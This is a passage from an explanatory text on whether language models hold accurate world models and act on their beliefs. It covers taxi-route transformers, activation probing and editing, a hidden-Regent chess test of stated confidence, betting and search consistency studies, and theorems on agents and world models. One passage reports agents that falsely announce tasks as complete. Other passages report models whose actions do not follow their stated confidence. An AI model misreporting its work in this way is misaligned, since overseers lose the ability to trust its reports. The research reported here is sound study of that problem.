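An illegal move could come from a missing street on the model's map or from a mistake about the taxi's position. The route alone can't show which, because it is the combined result of everything the model does. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) tried to separate the two causes by examining the random-walk model's activations.

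The researchers first looked for the model's internal code for each intersection. They averaged the activations over many visits to an intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections, which left a list of numbers characteristic of that place. To find the taxi's position in a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method identified the right intersection on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of the intersections.

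A map has to show which places each street connects, so codes for places are not enough. The researchers tested for these connections in two ways.

The steering test inserted the code for one intersection into the model, supplied a move, and measured which intersection's code grew the most. It replaced the rest of the prompt's activations with averages over many rides so that no particular route could supply the answer. The code for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%.

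The researchers trained eight probes, one for each direction of travel. Each probe used the activations from an ordinary ride to predict which intersection the taxi would reach if it went that way, even when it did not. The researchers kept a quarter of the starting intersections out of training so that the probes could not rely on memorising where the streets from those intersections led. The probes still picked the right intersection out of 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

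Neither score shows that the remaining streets are missing from the model's map. As a smaller model trained, its score on the steering test fell from 59.3% to 32.2% (counting the top five), while its score on the probing test rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. The researchers suspect that the steering test works less well as a model comes to rely on a longer history of positions, because the test supplies only one position. They therefore treat a high steering score as evidence that the model represents streets, but they don't treat a low score as evidence that it doesn't.

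### Testing whether the model uses the map

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses its map by editing its activations. Okcu and colleagues had also edited activations in their text maze, but with much less success.

Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move west of its destination, so the correct next move is east. Another intersection, T, is one move south of the destination, so a taxi there should go north. The researchers left the text of the ride unchanged and edited only the activations, subtracting the code for X and adding the code for T:

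h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

Here h is the list of activations at layer 11 and u is the code for an intersection. If the model uses the code to determine its location, it should now go north.

In 200 such cases, the model chose the move that was right for the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used the codes of random intersections instead. In a larger test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked in more than half the attempts for 94% of the intersections. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that changing the represented position changes the model's behaviour as expected from the map.

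The model has a mechanism for reaching its destination that is separate from its map of the streets. The researchers call it a goal compass, a pattern in the activations that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of long trips (18 to 32 moves) that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. A failure to arrive is therefore poor evidence of a bad map, because a model can follow real streets and still head the wrong way.

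### How the model loses its place

The model tracks its position by updating a running estimate. When the researchers erased the codes for earlier positions in rides of 27 to 34 moves, they could read the current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Erasing the codes for earlier moves made almost no difference. Because the model does not retrace the whole ride at each step, a weak estimate of its position can affect later steps.

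The estimates become unreliable partly because the intersection codes overlap, which researchers call superposition. The model has 1,600 activations per token at each layer, but nearly all the variation among the 4,516 codes fits into 244 dimensions, so they have to overlap. Activating the code for one intersection partly activates others that resemble it. This does no harm while the signal for the true position is strong. When that signal weakens or other activity in the same dimensions grows, the code for a wrong intersection can become the strongest.

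The model makes illegal turns mostly under conditions that were rare in its training. In the random-walk training data, the destination was typically nine moves from the start. Vafa and colleagues drew their map from rides in which it was typically 32 moves away, and Beckmann and colleagues call these rides the stress test. The model had learned from random walks to take indirect routes, so it was sometimes still far from its destination late in a ride. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the stress test. These states accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal move.

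The model made an illegal move in 8.5% of stress rides overall, and in 25.6% of those with adversarial detours at 75% of moves. A single forced move did not disturb the model's position signal any more than a move the model chose. But repeated detours kept the taxi far from its destination and on unlikely routes, where the signal was weaker.

The researchers sorted the illegal moves in the stress test by what was happening in the activations just before:

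| What the activations showed | Share of illegal moves |
|---|---|
| The strongest code belonged to a wrong intersection with a similar code | 25% |
| The strongest code belonged to a wrong intersection with an unrelated code | 29% |
| The right code was strongest, but wrong ones were also active and favoured the illegal move | 24% |
| A signal to give up and stop was active, along with a noisy position code | 16% |
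| The model gave illegal moves almost no probability, but random sampling picked one | 6% |

In the first two rows, the model fairly clearly had a false state belief. The third row is less clear, because a probe that reported only the strongest code would have given the right intersection, and an observer would have concluded that the model had the correct location. The last row is closest to an action error, since the program that picks a move from the model's probabilities happened to draw a very unlikely one.

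The model can lose its place without making an illegal move, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar codes. For 91% of intersections, the code is closer to the average for intersections with the same set of legal moves than to the average for any other set. If the model confuses two such intersections, its next move will usually still be legal, and it can then use the codes for its recent positions to recover its correct location. In a separate sample of stress rides, the strongest code was wrong at 1.5% of steps, and the model recovered within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

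### Restoring the right position

If the diagnosis is correct, strengthening the true position should reduce illegal moves. The researchers added the code for the correct intersection to the activations after every move and repeated all three tests:

| Test | Without help | With the correct position added |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reached the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
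| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The researchers also caused the problem deliberately. When the model had located the taxi correctly, they pushed its activations towards a wrong intersection whose code was also active. The model's next move then became illegal in up to 48% of cases, and each of those moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection.

With the repair, more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, perhaps because the model also has to plan a way back within a limited number of moves. The repair also requires someone to know the taxi's true position, which the researchers worked out by following the moves on the real map. It is therefore a good test of the diagnosis, but in practice it resembles an external check rather than a way for the model to correct itself.

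### What the compression test had measured

Beckmann and colleagues' results also suggest a different reading of the compression score. Vafa and colleagues had taken a failure to mean that the model did not recognise that two routes led to the same place. In a check of 146 pairs of routes, Beckmann's team could read the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

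The errors arose later, as the model continued the routes. To show this, the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away. The model still represented the correct intersection at the end of nearly every route. But the compression score fell from 0.983 for the closest destinations to 0.167 for the most distant, because longer continuations gave the model more chances to lose track of its position.

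The scoring rule magnifies these errors. Suppose each of the 30 continuations has 60 moves, and the model is inconsistent on one move in 2,000, at random. The chance that all 1,800 moves pass is (1 − 1/2000)^1800, or about 41%, so a model that is consistent on 99.95% of moves would fail more than half its compression tests.

A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller model scored 0.404 on compression but avoided illegal moves in only 1.8% of stress rides. Two routes can pass the compression test because the model makes the same mistakes after both.

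### What the second verdict changes

The random-walk model's general belief about the street layout was mostly sound, but its state belief about its own position went wrong. The routes alone could not have shown this. More training on the street layout would therefore do little to fix the model, while practice on long rides, or regular confirmation of its position, might help a good deal.

The practical warning from Vafa and colleagues still holds, because the random-walk model makes illegal moves, and these would matter to a passenger even though the model's internal map is good. The model also still falls short by their definition of success, which is based on the routes a model can produce. The 2026 results overturn only their explanation for why this model fails.

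The taxi model is also a simple case because the city never changes, each move has one definite result, and the researchers could compare every internal representation with a complete map. They could not do the same for a general-purpose agent, because there is no complete map of its world.

### The models trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on the other two models and found no comparable map:

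| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Correct next intersection in the probing test | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Exact set of legal moves read from an intersection's code | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Stress rides with no illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

The 12.7% figure for the shortest-path model counts only intersections that the researchers could read very reliably from average activations, so it doesn't measure how often the model represents the taxi's position. The model clearly has some information about that position, because in a separate experiment a trained probe found the current intersection 92.3% of the time, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues had reported.

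The shortest-path model seems to make less use of its internal representation of position, though. Editing the position made this model choose the matching move in 26.8% of cases, up from 3.8% without the edit. For the models trained on random walks, the rate rose from almost zero to between 82% and 87%. The trained probe's codes worked even less well for editing than the simple averages did, although the probe read the position more accurately.

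These results do not prove that the shortest-path models have no map. The researchers developed their methods on the random-walk model, and those methods might not detect a different kind of map. The low scores for streets are also hard to interpret, because probes had trouble reading even the current position at intersections they had not been trained on. But nothing so far suggests that these models have an accurate map despite their errors, and the original verdict is still better supported for them.

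Both models did learn a working goal compass, which fits their training. A model trained only on efficient routes can predict many moves from the direction of the destination, but it gets little practice at finding a route after a taxi has strayed somewhere unexpected.

The amount of training does not explain the difference. The noisy shortest-path model had the same size and design as the random-walk model and processed more text, 8.4 billion tokens compared with 4.7 billion. However, it was trained on fewer distinct rides, because its tokens came from five passes through a smaller training set.

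*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in an independent experiment. The researchers trained models on small grids, some on random walks and others on finding shortest paths, then erased the record of past directions at different layers. From layer 8 of 12 onward, the random-walk model could complete a loop perfectly without that record, so it must already have computed its position. The shortest-path models depended on the record throughout the network. Further training on random walks helped one of them perform better on new grids but did not remove this dependence.

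The grids had only 16 intersections, with new names each time, so the models had to learn each layout from the prompt instead of memorising one city. The result supports the idea that a model learns more about a place from wandering than from efficient travel, but it does not show how the Manhattan models work.

### Newer training methods

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) tried to improve these maps by training a model to predict its own next activations as well as the next move. This is possible only if the current activations contain everything about the past that matters for the future, so the training should push the model to keep a compact record of where it is.

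On the random-walk data, the method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. With random detours at 75% of moves, it raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. Most of the difference from the original figures of 0.50 and 74% has other causes. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, used a different model size, and tested only on pairs of intersections up to 50 moves apart.

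Beckmann and colleagues scored the models again with the original test code:

| Model trained on random walks | Compression | Stress rides with no illegal move | Adversarial detour rides that arrived | Steps at which the position was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large model | 0.524 | 91.5% | 63.1% | 1.52% |
| Smaller model, ordinary training | 0.523 | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.56% |
| Smaller model, next-activation training | 0.556 | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.24% |

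Most of the improvement in behaviour came with the smaller model and its longer training rather than with the new method. The method had more effect on the model's internal picture, cutting the rate of position errors by more than half and raising the street-probing score from 81.9% to 94.8%. The compression score barely reflected either change.

Better training methods have done less to improve models that learn from shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict up to eight moves ahead. They warn that this training can teach a model streets that do not exist. In a toy example, one route goes from A through C to E and another from B through D to E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which appears in neither route, because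 C and D both lead to E.

To counter this, they also trained the model to match its long-range predictions to the activations it produces when it follows the route one move at a time. The best version raised the compression score from 0.108 to 0.143 and, with detours at 1% of moves, raised the share of valid routes from 69.2% to 73.3%, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. In the original experiments, the model trained on random walks had scored 0.50 on compression and produced valid routes 99% of the time with the same rate of detours.

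## Chess with a hidden piece: asking for the belief apart from the move

Researchers could read the taxi model's position from its activations. People who use commercial models such as Gemini or GPT usually can't see the activations, but they can ask the model what it believes. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) did this in chess games where one fact was hidden. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated where it thought the opponent's most important piece was.

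The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was almost always wrong when it was confident. It captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be the hidden piece, and only one was. Newer models did much better in a follow-up. But other experiments suggest that a model does not always act on the belief it states, which is a problem for companies that let an agent act alone whenever its stated confidence is high.

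### A secret that can move

In Regent Chess, which Joshi designed, each side has one royal piece, the Regent, and whoever takes the other side's Regent wins. The king starts as the Regent. From the fourth turn, a player can secretly transfer the role to any of their other pieces, and can do so again 15 moves later. The opponent sees the whole board but doesn't learn of the transfer.

A player can sometimes infer that the opponent's king is no longer the Regent. A player whose king is still the Regent has to respond to check, as in ordinary chess, so an opponent who leaves their king in check must have transferred the royal status to another piece. The software logs every transfer, so a researcher can look up the true Regent on any turn.

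An observer can infer little about what the model believes from a move alone. If the model captures a queen, it may think the queen is the Regent or may simply want to win a queen. With trivia questions, the model gives an answer but takes no separate action to compare it with. Asking for a belief and a move on the same turn lets an observer check whether the belief is true and whether the move fits it.

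In one game, the model assigned a 70% probability to the Regent being on one square, 20% to a second, and none to a third. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and that piece turned out to be the Regent. The model won despite its false belief, much like the invoice agent whose payment arrived only because the old bank forwarded it.

The model gave its belief and its move in a single response, so writing one may have influenced the other.

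### Scoring one turn by hand

The model lists the squares it considers most likely, with a probability for each, and gives the remaining probability to "some other piece". Suppose the opponent has ten pieces left. The model gives 60% to the queen, 20% to a rook and 10% to the king, which leaves 10% for the other seven pieces. It captures the queen, and the game continues. According to the log, the Regent was a knight, which the model had not named.

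The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the piece was the Regent and 0 if it was not. Lower is better. The average for the three named pieces is

[(0.6 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²] / 3 ≈ 0.137.

A player who knew nothing could give each of the ten pieces 10% and would score 0.010 on the same three pieces, 0.127 better than the model. If the queen had been the Regent, the model would have scored 0.070 and this uniform guess 0.277.

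A second analysis covers only captured pieces, where the model scores 0.6² = 0.36 for the queen and the uniform guess scores 0.01. Because the model gave the queen at least 50%, the turn also counts as a wrong high-confidence capture.

The average over named pieces does not directly penalise the model for leaving out the knight. In the follow-up, Joshi (2026, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*) used a score that does, by including the probability left for unnamed pieces. On this turn, the squared errors sum to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.22, compared with 0.12 for the uniform guess.

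### One correct capture in 62

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played 80 games in two batches against a simple chess program with a fixed strategy. None of its 22 high-confidence captures in the first batch hit the Regent, and one of 40 did in the second. Its Brier score for captured pieces in the first batch was 0.1445, about seven times the uniform guess's 0.0203. Its beliefs were also worse than the uniform guess over all turns after transfers became possible, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second.

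Captured pieces are not a random sample, because the opposing program transfers royal status when its Regent comes under attack and favours well-defended pieces as the new Regent. A piece that the model can capture is therefore unlikely to be the Regent. This helps explain why most captures missed, but not why the model was confident. A well-calibrated player would account for this behaviour and rarely give an exposed piece a 50% chance of being the Regent.

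The difficulty of the task does not excuse the confidence either, because a player who cannot locate the Regent should spread the probability over many pieces. None of the methods Joshi tested, including a purpose-built tracking program, reliably beat the uniform guess against this opponent, partly because the timing of its transfers is close to random.

It is less clear that the model has a particular problem with hidden information. Joshi argues that it does, because about 99% of its shortfall at captures came from the high-confidence ones, whereas a generally overconfident model would score badly everywhere. But much of this concentration comes from squaring the errors. Giving 80% to something false adds 0.64 to the error score, while giving it 10% adds 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the score of any overconfident model. A separate benchmark had also ranked this model the worst calibrated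 of 15, so general overconfidence could explain much of the result.

The model's moves seem to have been largely unrelated to its stated beliefs. In the 91 captures analysed, the captured square was missing from the model's list 73.6% of the time, about what chance would produce. The list covered only the model's top candidates, so the model may have considered some of the missing squares without listing them.

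Ordinary performance measures can hide such problems. With extended reasoning switched off, another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, made only legal moves and cost about 28 times less per game, but it gave a valid set of probabilities only 3.8% of the time.

### Newer models and a rebuilt experiment

In the follow-up, Joshi asked the model for its move and its belief in separate requests, and the model couldn't see the move it had just chosen when it gave its belief. The table shows how often high-confidence captures hit the Regent in both experiments.

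| Model | Original experiment | Rebuilt experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 (2%) | 20 of 235 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 (14%) | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shorter output limit | 7 of 24 (29%) | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 4 of 10 (40%) | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 (50%) | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 122 of 202 (60%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 59 of 84 (70%) |

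The small samples in the original experiment support only the broad contrast between Flash-Lite and the strongest model. The rebuilt experiment gives much better evidence that the 1-in-62 result does not describe newer models. However, Flash-Lite is also a smaller, cheaper model than Flash, so release date alone does not explain the improvement.

The newer models were still far from reliable. Across all captures, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about the same as the uniform guess. Its advantage on other turns shrank as the game went on. Some of the early advantage may come from simply naming the king, because the opponent usually makes its first transfer between its fourth and twelfth moves.

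The way of asking also mattered. On a single day, Flash-Lite played 100 games under each setup. Its beliefs were worse than the uniform guess by 0.053 in the original setup and by 0.010 in the rebuilt one, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The rebuilt setup changed six things at once, including how much reasoning the model could do before answering, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

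In preliminary tests, Joshi also asked the model for a probability for every remaining piece. In the first 25 moves, the share of valid answers fell from 90.4% to 24.6%, mostly because the model listed pieces that were gone or omitted pieces that remained. Giving the model the list of pieces fixed most of these errors, but its probabilities then changed when only the order of the list changed.

The newer models' moves usually fit their confident beliefs. When they could capture the true Regent and had given that piece at least a 50% chance of being the Regent, Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash captured it 181 out of 203 times. In the original games, Flash-Lite had done so once in six chances. This is only suggestive, because a model might capture an exposed piece for other reasons.

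### Bets, searches and challenges

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reports more direct tests of whether models act on their beliefs. The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which are now well behind the best.

In the first test, they took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked each model how likely the event was. They then told the model the market's probability and asked it to bet some of an imaginary $100. If a model believes an event is 60% likely and the market says 45.4%, it should bet on "yes". One standard rule, the Kelly criterion, also gives the size of the bet:

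share of capital = (p − m) / (1 − m) = (0.60 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) ≈ 27%

where p is the model's probability and m is the market's.

Each model bet on the side its own forecast favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their forecasts more than half the time. The models mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed the rule for sizing bets, so they were not betting at random. The sizes of the bets are weaker evidence than the sides, because a prompt used to check whether the models could bet properly on a coin toss included a worked example that recommended $13.30 on "no" where the Kelly criterion gives $40.

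The second test used 400 trivia questions. Each model first answered from memory, and the researchers measured its confidence. They then asked the questions again and offered a search tool. They told the model that the tool was reliably correct and that it should search only if it was unsure. A consistent model would search more often when its confidence was low, but models sometimes didn't search even when their confidence was near zero.

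In the third test, the researchers told each model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. They scored each model from −1 to 1, where 1 means it always kept confident answers more often than doubtful ones. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 across four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

These scores rely on token probabilities to measure confidence, and a different measure can reverse the result. On SimpleQA, Llama scored −0.89 with token probabilities, which means that the more confident it seemed in an answer, the more likely it was to abandon it. It scored 0.64 on the same questions when the researchers measured confidence by how often 100 repeated answers agreed.

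### Did the report or the action go wrong?

A gap between a model's confidence and its actions has two main explanations. The model may misreport the belief that guides its action, or it may report its belief correctly but not act on it. Llama's reversal on SimpleQA favours the first, at least for token probabilities. Pal and colleagues think both contribute.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed one test for faulty reports and another for actions that don't follow the reports. Suppose a model reports a 40% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients and, in a separate conversation about each patient, diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 30 of those 50 have the disease, compared with 10 of the other 50, the diagnoses contain information that the reports left out, which points to faulty reports. The other test checks whether the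 model becomes more likely to diagnose the disease as its reported probability rises. If it doesn't, the model isn't using the reported probability to make its diagnoses.

Both tests covered four models and four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations, the model's choices contained information missing from its reports. Adding the choice to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Choices clearly moved with the reports in nine combinations and clearly broke the expected pattern in only one. On these tasks, incomplete reports were more common than actions that didn't follow the reports.

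But the reports and choices came from separate runs, and a model can reach different beliefs each time it reasons. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason several times about the same case and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on the reasoning the model wrote before answering. A choice can therefore add information because it comes from a second attempt at the problem, even if the model reported its belief correctly both times. A second attempt could also explain some of the reversed bets, because the betting prompt told the model to form a new estimate.

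Smolin and Wilder also found that the gap is much smaller in stronger models. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the strongest models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest well, and one stated probability gave over 90% of that predictive power.

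They also tested whether models follow an instructed threshold. If a bet wins r points when an event happens and loses one point otherwise, it is worth taking when the event's probability is above

t = 1 / (r + 1).

With r = 4, the threshold is 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the correct thresholds, whether the prompt described a bet, the penalties for mistakes or the threshold itself. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the wording, and these models often bet only at a higher probability.

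Confidence can also directly affect what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers edited the activations of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its internal confidence. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest.

None of this shows that the confidence is justified. Reported confidence may even track the model's decision to answer rather than its chance of being right. On SimpleQA, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that one measure of Gemma 3's confidence differed greatly between questions it chose to answer and questions it declined, but hardly at all between right and wrong answers.

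### When an agent may act only above a threshold

Suppose a company lets its invoice agent pay without review when the agent is at least 95% sure that the account number is current. A human check costs €10, and fixing a payment to the wrong account costs €200. If p is the probability that the number is current, paying without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × €200, which equals the €10 cost of a check when p = 95%. The threshold is therefore sensible if the agent's stated confidence is accurate and it pays the account it named.

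Now suppose the agent states 98% confidence on 800 invoices, and all of them pass. The table compares what might happen next:

| Situation | Payments to the right account | Misdirected payments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is accurate and the agent acts on it | 98% | 16 | €3,200 |
| The agent reports 98%, but the belief behind its payments deserves and has only 90% confidence | 90% | 80 | €16,000 |
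| The named account is right 98% of the time, but the agent pays that account only 90% of the time | 88.2% | about 94 | about €18,900 |
| A person checks every invoice | 100% | 0 | €8,000 |

The third row assumes that whenever the agent pays a different account from the one it named, the money goes to a wrong account, and that this is equally likely whether or not the named account is right. The share of correct payments is then 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%. In both failures, the company would have saved money by checking every payment. Raising the threshold to 97% would change nothing, because the agent states 98% every time.

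The company can correct for reports that overstate the agent's belief by comparing past reports with what happened. If answers reported at 98% confidence were right only about 90% of the time, it can send future invoices with that rating to a person. The same correction would help if the agent really was 98% confident but was wrong 10% of the time. It works only while new errors resemble the old ones.

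If the agent's action doesn't depend on what it reports, checking its answers would find nothing wrong, because they are right 98% of the time. The company has to check the payments themselves. It can also have a program compare the account in the payment command with the one the agent named, and stop the payment if they differ.

A program should also enforce the threshold, because a model may not follow one written in its prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers told models they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models mostly kept answering when they should have abstained, even though their stated confidence was informative. A simple rule that used that confidence to decide when to abstain would have avoided large losses, though such a rule doesn't help when the model's report is wrong.

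The threshold also has to be retested whenever the model or setup changes. A rule that allowed captures only at 50% confidence would have been right 2% of the time with Flash-Lite in the original chess experiment and 70% of the time with Gemini 3.8 Flash in the rebuilt one. The threshold should be tested during the actual task. When Joshi showed Flash-Lite isolated chess positions, 89.3% of its responses were valid, but in full games only 60.9% were.

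## Two theorems on belief and behaviour: why success in short tasks reveals little

A company that can neither read an agent's activations nor rely on its stated confidence can still look at the agent's track record. But many of the tasks people give agents are short, bounded action loops, and an agent can succeed at any number of these while holding a false belief. A long run of successes on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agent's beliefs are sound.

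Researchers at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent succeeds at long and varied goals, its choices must contain an accurate model of its environment. Their second theorem shows that when an agent succeeds only at one-step goals, even perfectly, its choices put no limit on how wrong its model could be.

### How a false belief survives a short task

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a program that matches incoming payments to invoices. The agent believes that invoice numbers always have five digits. Every number so far has, from 10000 to 98214, so the program reads the first five digits of each payment reference. The agent runs it on this year's 300 payments. All of them match, and the session ends. Next spring the company issues invoice 100001. The program reads that number as 10000 and credits the payment to the company's first invoice.

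A loop tests a belief only if some action turns out differently when the belief is false, and if the result comes back before the loop ends. One six-digit number would have exposed the agent's mistake, but this year's payments contained none. In other cases the result comes too late. For example, the agent might schedule a yearly archive for 31 December because it wrongly believes the company's financial year ends then. That action depends on the false belief, but nothing goes wrong until long after the session.

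Repeating the same tests doesn't help. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that the five-digit rule is right. The program passes whether the rule is right or wrong, so after 1,000 passes the chance is still

(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 70%.

The number of successes matters only if a false belief could have caused a failure. Now suppose that if the rule were wrong, one test payment in a hundred would have a six-digit number and fail. After m passes, the chance that the rule is right is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.99^m), which is 74% after 20 passes and 98% after 300.

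The agent often decides when the loop ends. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report a task as complete when the system's state shows it is not. In AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, these false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents designed to announce that they had finished. They were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after very little exploration.

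### What success at long goals guarantees

The first theorem comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has a set of states and a set of actions. Taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P, called a transition probability. They use "world model" narrowly, to mean an estimate of all these probabilities.

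A simple goal is to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal chains several simple goals together, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the chain. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot can either carry out a sequence of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

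The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 0.9 × 60% = 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n. An observer can then work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

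|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, when P = 0.5, n = 2 and δ = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.75. The table compares this with the limits for two agents that are competent at much longer goals.

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error | Estimates this allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
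| 0.01 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.03 |

The first guarantee excludes no estimate, because every estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of a true value of 0.5. At the same failure rate, the formula doesn't exclude any estimate until the depth reaches 4.

The possible error in the last row is twice the probability itself, even though the row looks precise. The formula therefore allows an estimate of zero, which means the event may be missing from the model altogether. At this failure rate, the formula rules that out only if the goals have a depth of at least 208. This is a serious gap if the 1% event is a command wiping a folder.

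The formula gives an upper bound on the error in the agent's model, so when the bound is high, the model could be good or bad.

### Recovering a probability from either-or goals

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two outcomes and watching which one it pursues. Imagine a robot in front of a door that opens on 30% of pushes. A tester gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the green button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
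- Press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't influence the door, so its best policy is to press the button for the more likely outcome. With k = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so it should press red. With k = 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it should press green. The tester raises k by one each time, sees the robot switch to green at k = 3 out of 10, and concludes that the door opens about 30% of the time.

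Each push takes two sub-goals, one to go to the door and push it and one to get the required result. Ten pushes and the button press make a goal of depth 21. More pushes allow a finer estimate, so the error shrinks as depth grows. The estimate is less precise for a less competent robot. With a failure rate of 50%, the robot could switch at any k from 2 to 4.

The same procedure might expose a false belief. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices closely fit its own world model, the procedure recovers that model whether or not it is accurate. A robot that thought the door opened 70% of the time would switch at 7, and a tester who knew the true figure would spot the mistake. This depends on the agent acting on its beliefs, and the models in Pal and colleagues' betting tests often did not.

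### The experiment with imperfect agents

Real agents may be excellent at some long goals and very poor at others. An agent that always fails at even one achievable goal has a δ of 1 by the theorem's strict definition, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Richens and colleagues therefore tested whether they could still recover a world model from such agents.

The experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents explored it at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, built a model from what they saw, and planned with it. A simplified version of the either-or procedure then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, without access to their models. The table shows the average error for ten agents at each level of experience.

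| Steps of exploration | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every level of experience and every goal depth. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model from the experienced agents, because their average failure rate on deep goals was low. Using deeper goals improved the recovered model much less for the inexperienced agents, whose own models were poor.

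This is encouraging for the method, but it was an easy case. The agents planned with an explicit model, so the researchers knew there was one to find, and the environment had only 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. The average error can also be small even when the relative errors on rare events are large.

### Why perfect success at one step reveals nothing

The second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always makes the best possible choice, its choices leave every value from 0 to 1 possible for each transition probability.

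A one-step goal requires an agent only to rank its actions. Suppose an invoice agent can pay by bank transfer or by cheque, and its goal is for the money to arrive at the next step. Transfer is the right choice if transfers arrive 95% of the time and cheques 10%, but also if the figures are 30% and 20%, or 2% and 1%. If the two methods are equally reliable, either choice is right whatever the probability. The agent can therefore make the right choice every time while believing that transfers almost always arrive, even if they usually fail.

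The player in the Connect-4 example had a similar advantage, because it could choose legal moves without looking at the board. The door test removes this advantage by making the robot compare two possible results of the same action. To choose well, the robot needs to know how often the door opens, and a ranking of doors would not be enough.

The theorem allows that an agent with only one-step goals may still have learned an accurate model, which a probe might find. Most short tasks for language agents have more than one step, so they fall between the cases the two theorems cover, and success on them gives some evidence about the world model but not much.

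### The case for trusting a capable agent

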